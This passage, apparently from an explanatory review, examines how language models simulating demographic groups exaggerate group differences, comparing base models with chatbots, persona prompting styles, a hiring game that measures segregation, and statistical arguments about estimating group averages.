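Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 it began to write nonsense, and its answers contained more rare words than people's did only because nonsense words are rare. On the other three measures of variety, which cover meaning and difficulty ratings, its answers still varied less than those of real group members.

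The formula shows why nonsense appears so soon as the temperature rises. If one sensible word has a probability of 99.9% and 50,000 absurd words share the remaining 0.1% equally, a temperature of 1.4 raises the absurd words' combined probability to about 14%, so one soon turns up in any paragraph. Before nonsense appears, raising the temperature mostly changes the phrasing. "I often face obstacles" may become "I frequently run into barriers", but the simulated writer still describes a life made up of obstacles.

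The failure of temperature does not settle whether training for likely text causes the uniformity, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt it. During this training, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70% of the texts by a group's members continue in one way and 30% in another, and the model gives the more common continuation a probability of *q*. Its average penalty is

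$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the common continuation a probability *q* of exactly 0.7. If *q* were 0.99, the penalty would be 1.39. Training of this kind therefore rewards a model for matching the variety in its training text. All four models in the study had also been trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations, which may have caused their uniformity.

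### Chatbots and base models

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chatbots built from them. The models answered 59 questions from Pew's 2019 survey on economic inequality. They answered each question 100 times in their own words, either as an American in general or as a member of one of six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. Another language model then matched each answer to one of the survey's four options.

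The researchers measured the difference between two groups as the share of one group's answers that would have to change for it to match the other group. Differences between the groups simulated by base models averaged 66–70% of the real differences, while those simulated by chatbots were 2.0 to 2.2 times the real size. The base models also better reproduced which groups were close together and which were far apart.

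The chatbots repeated themselves much more than the base model, even at a temperature of 1.5. Two of their answers to the same question had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as two of the base model's answers. This uniformity alone could explain the doubled differences, since even a narrow gap between two groups becomes a total one when every simulated member gives the group's more common answer.

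Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a cause that fits the distinction between first-order and second-order answers. Later training gives a model one stable character, the helpful assistant, so a model asked to answer as a Republican may give an assistant's idea of a Republican, much like an outsider's imitation. A base model has no such default character. The researchers acknowledge that their results also fit a simpler explanation, that later training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, whatever role it is given.

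Some of the gap between the base models and the chatbots may come from the prompts. The base models saw a transcript in which an interviewee had just said "I am a Democrat", while the chatbots were told to answer as a person with that attribute. The base models also probably shrink group differences more than the figures suggest, because sampling error makes varied answers look more different between groups than they are. About a fifth of the base models' answers were unusable, which left roughly 80 per question. If answers are spread evenly over four options, two sets of 80 from the *same* group will differ by about 11% through chance alone.

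Still, two other results support the same conclusion. The base models to which Kang and colleagues gave long backstories also tended to understate the gaps between partisans. In an appendix to their study of toxic comments, Amin and colleagues compared base models with chatbots at estimating what percentage of women would object to a comment. For Gemma 3 12B, further training cut the variance of the estimates by a factor of 33 but raised the average error in one direction from about 1 percentage point to 10. Ministral 3 14B changed similarly, with its error rising from about 2 points to 9. Later training seems to make a model more consistent but, at least on this task, also more prone to err in one direction.

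A base model is therefore better for getting varied answers, but it doesn't simulate respondents accurately. The base models' simulated surveys were more accurate than a flat guess of 25% for every option in only 11 of 21 comparisons, measured by the share of answers in the wrong category. It is also unknown whether any of this applies to the largest models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

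### Prompts that play down identity

When a prompt describes someone only as a Black woman, it may reasonably lead the model to make that identity the focus of its answer. Wang and colleagues added a reminder that being a Black woman was only one part of her identity, then asked where she liked to go on holiday. The reminder made little difference in any of the four models.

Personas that leave out demographic identity worked better for users who only want a range of ideas. The researchers asked three questions, such as what harm might come from an app for renting other people's personalities, and collected 99 answers for each kind of prompt. Some prompts gave a race, gender or age. Others gave a Myers-Briggs personality type, a star sign, a political leaning or a random persona of at least five sentences, such as someone who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice. The random personas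 produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. In Wizard Vicuna, star signs and personality types did well. Answers without any persona usually had the narrowest range.

Part of this variety is superficial, because the models tended to mention the persona's details, and a remark about a cat makes an answer more distinctive without adding an idea. The test also had no human benchmark. It shows that a prompt can get varied suggestions from a model without naming a race, but a prompt about cats can't tell a researcher how Black and White people's answers differ.

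*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine ways of stating an identity in a prompt, combining three formats with three kinds of description. The prompt could tell the model that it was a Hispanic woman, ask it to think of one, or have it continue an interview in which the speaker had already given her gender and ethnicity. The prompt could describe her with a plain label, a form-like phrase such as "a person of gender 'female'", or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

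Names and interviews reduced stereotyped wording in all five models. Fewer Black personas described themselves with words such as "resilience" and "strength", and fewer non-White personas dwelt on "heritage" and "culture". Some models also answered English questions partly or wholly in Spanish when playing a Hispanic person, and these prompts nearly eliminated such answers. The study did not measure how difficult the personas' lives seemed, so it is unclear whether better prompts reduce difficulty inflation.

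The benefit of names is less certain than that of interviews. The researchers gathered 100 texts per group using ten different surnames, but when they used a label instead, they repeated the same one for all 100 texts, so the prompts with names were already more varied. The models also mistook some surnames typical of Black Americans for French ones, and described one Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

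Names did not help much on survey questions. For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, the average distance from real answers was 0.14 with a direct label, 0.12 with a label in an interview, and 0.14 with surnames in every format. Random answers would have been 0.25 away. A name that conveys identity only faintly may reduce stereotypes by making the groups more alike. This is welcome in self-descriptions but doesn't help with questions on which the groups really disagree.

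### Differences learned from a few cases

In the explanations so far, a model's picture of a group comes from its training. A hiring game shows that models can also produce group differences while doing a task. Wu and colleagues adapted the game from research on people by Bai and colleagues and others. For each of 40 jobs in an imaginary city, the player recommends one of four applicants, who each come from a different invented people, the Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki. The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. After each choice, the player learns whether the worker succeeded. Unknown to the player, every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

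The researchers measured how unevenly each people was spread over the types of job:

$$\text{segregation} = 2 - \text{average entropy of a group's jobs}$$

The segregation score is 0 if every group gets an equal share of each type of job and 2 if each group does only one type. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, about 65% higher, and all of them scored above people. These figures understate the difference, because random hiring scores 0.25 when each group gets only about ten jobs. Measured from that baseline, the models segregated nearly twice as much as people did.

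Tech Brew gives the example of a model that hired a doctor who turned out to be unsuccessful. The model then avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and gave members of the group jobs as janitors instead.

For most models, the pattern of who got which job changed between runs about as much as it did between human players. If the models had learned associations with the invented names in training, the same people should have ended up as janitors every time. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without reasoning first. It had one of the highest segregation scores, 1.79, and its pattern was much more stable from run to run, so some of its segregation may reflect the sound of the names or their order in the prompt.

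Segregation doesn't lower the player's average score in this game, because any way of hiring earns an average of 36 points out of 40. A model that has had three good Tufa doctors would gain nothing on average by trying an Aima, so its hiring choices aren't evidence of a belief that the groups differ. But people segregated less under the same incentives.

Several changes to the game had little or no effect:

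- Asking the models to reason first usually lowered the scores only slightly.
- Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no reliable difference in three of the four models tested.
- Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, helped some of them a little.

A bonus for variety worked far better. For each hire, the player earned an extra 1/(1 + *n*) points, where *n* was the number of people from that group already hired for that type of job. A second Tufa doctor was therefore worth half a point less than a first Aima doctor. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini segregated less than random hiring would. But the bonus rewards equal treatment directly, so it may not change what the model has inferred about the groups.

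Information about individuals also reduced segregation. In another version, the models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the segregation score by 0.70 on average, and even adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Simulated surveys seem to work differently, since Wang, Shan and Ku found that longer profiles did not weaken the effect of group labels.

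The game shows that a model can treat groups differently without having inherited a stereotype about them. This may not be why models exaggerate when they speak as Republicans or blind people, since a model simulating a respondent has not just hired forty members of the group. Inherited associations are also easy to find. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), models rated how well their simulated colleagues suited various jobs. The ratings were nearly equal when the colleagues were identified only by numbers. When they had names and short descriptions, the ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.52, although the descriptions didn't mention skills or experience. The highest rating was for Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, as a data scientist.

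### When models estimate averages better than people

None of these remedies makes a model a reliable substitute for a member of a group. Amin and colleagues argue that models can still estimate what a group thinks on average better than people can, including the group's own members.

Their argument is statistical. Suppose a group's true average is unknown, and someone estimates it by asking one member. That answer is right on average, but its expected squared error is the variance *v* of opinion within the group. A model's estimate has a systematic error *b* and varies from one attempt to the next with variance *s*². The model is the better source whenever

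$$b^2 + s^2 < v$$

A chatbot gives nearly the same estimate each time, so *s*² is tiny, and the model is more accurate than a single group member unless it is badly biased or the group is nearly unanimous. Averaging the answers of *n* members reduces their error to *v*/*n*, so with enough members, people become more accurate than the model. For women's reactions to the toxic comments, the average answer of three to five women was about as accurate as the model's estimate.

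People who guess what a group thinks, instead of giving their own opinion, have a harder time. Their guesses share errors, because they read the same news and know similar people. If each guess has a bias *b* and a variance *s*², and the errors of any two people correlate at *ρ*, the expected squared error of the average of *k* guesses is

$$b^2 + \rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{k}$$

Only the last term shrinks as more people guess. With a bias of 10 points, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.2, even a very large crowd would typically be off by 15 points. This is why a model can be more accurate than a small crowd that includes insiders.

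Amin and colleagues expect models to have the advantage when a group is large and varied, when there is money for only a few human answers, or when the available people are outsiders. They expect the advantage to weaken for small or narrowly defined groups. On ratings of chatbot safety, all 16 models they tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from Generation Z to less educated Generation Z men.

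More reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. For a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, when 89% did. Its estimate reflected whom the comment was about rather than how people would react to it.

In another appendix, Amin and colleagues checked whether the predicted *difference* between two groups on each comment matched the real one. This check matters most for anyone interested in group differences, because a model can estimate two groups' averages quite well from how nasty each comment is, without predicting where the groups disagree. For men and women, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human insiders, but only between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning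 setting. All the correlations were low, so people weren't good at this either.

Asking for estimates instead of imitations does not always prevent exaggeration. When Jeoung and colleagues asked models to place the two American parties on a scale, the models placed them further apart than people did.

### An accurate average and a convincing member

A model that can estimate a group's average accurately may still portray its members badly. Grief-Albert and colleagues show this most directly, because they had the same models both answer as individual people and estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average share of answers in the wrong category, which is 27% for a guess that gives every option an equal share.

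| Model | Answering as individuals | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B, chatbot | 46% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 25% | 28% |
| Olmo 3 7B, chatbot | 37% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 32B, chatbot | 43% | 19% |

The larger Olmo chatbot made more than twice as many errors when it played the respondents as when it estimated their answers. So it could estimate fairly well how opinion was divided, but its answers as a member of the group did not reflect this. Claude Opus 4.6, which only made estimates, was wrong by 14%. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* reports a similar result for Llama 3.3 70B, which was good at picking the majority view but usually gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%.

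As with the inkblots, answers that vary realistically make worse predictions. Suppose members rate the difficulty of their lives at 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that always predicts 3.0 has an average squared error of 1.2², or 1.44, when compared with randomly chosen members. A model whose ratings have the same average and spread as the members' has an error of 2.88, twice as large, because its own variation adds to theirs. A developer who selects models for accurate guesses may therefore be selecting models that understate the variation within groups.

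One remedy is to ask a chatbot for the percentages and then draw the simulated answers at random in those proportions. If 60% of a group supports a policy, about 60 out of 100 simulated members will support it. This corrects the spread of answers to each question, but a simulated person's answers to different questions will be unrelated. If 60% support one policy and 60% support another, about 36% of the simulated members will support both. In the real group, that share could be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on how the two opinions are related.

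The lottery also doesn't reduce exaggeration in text. A paragraph about being blind can imply the correct difficulty rating but mention only blindness, whereas the people whose ratings were averaged write about their jobs, their children and the rent.
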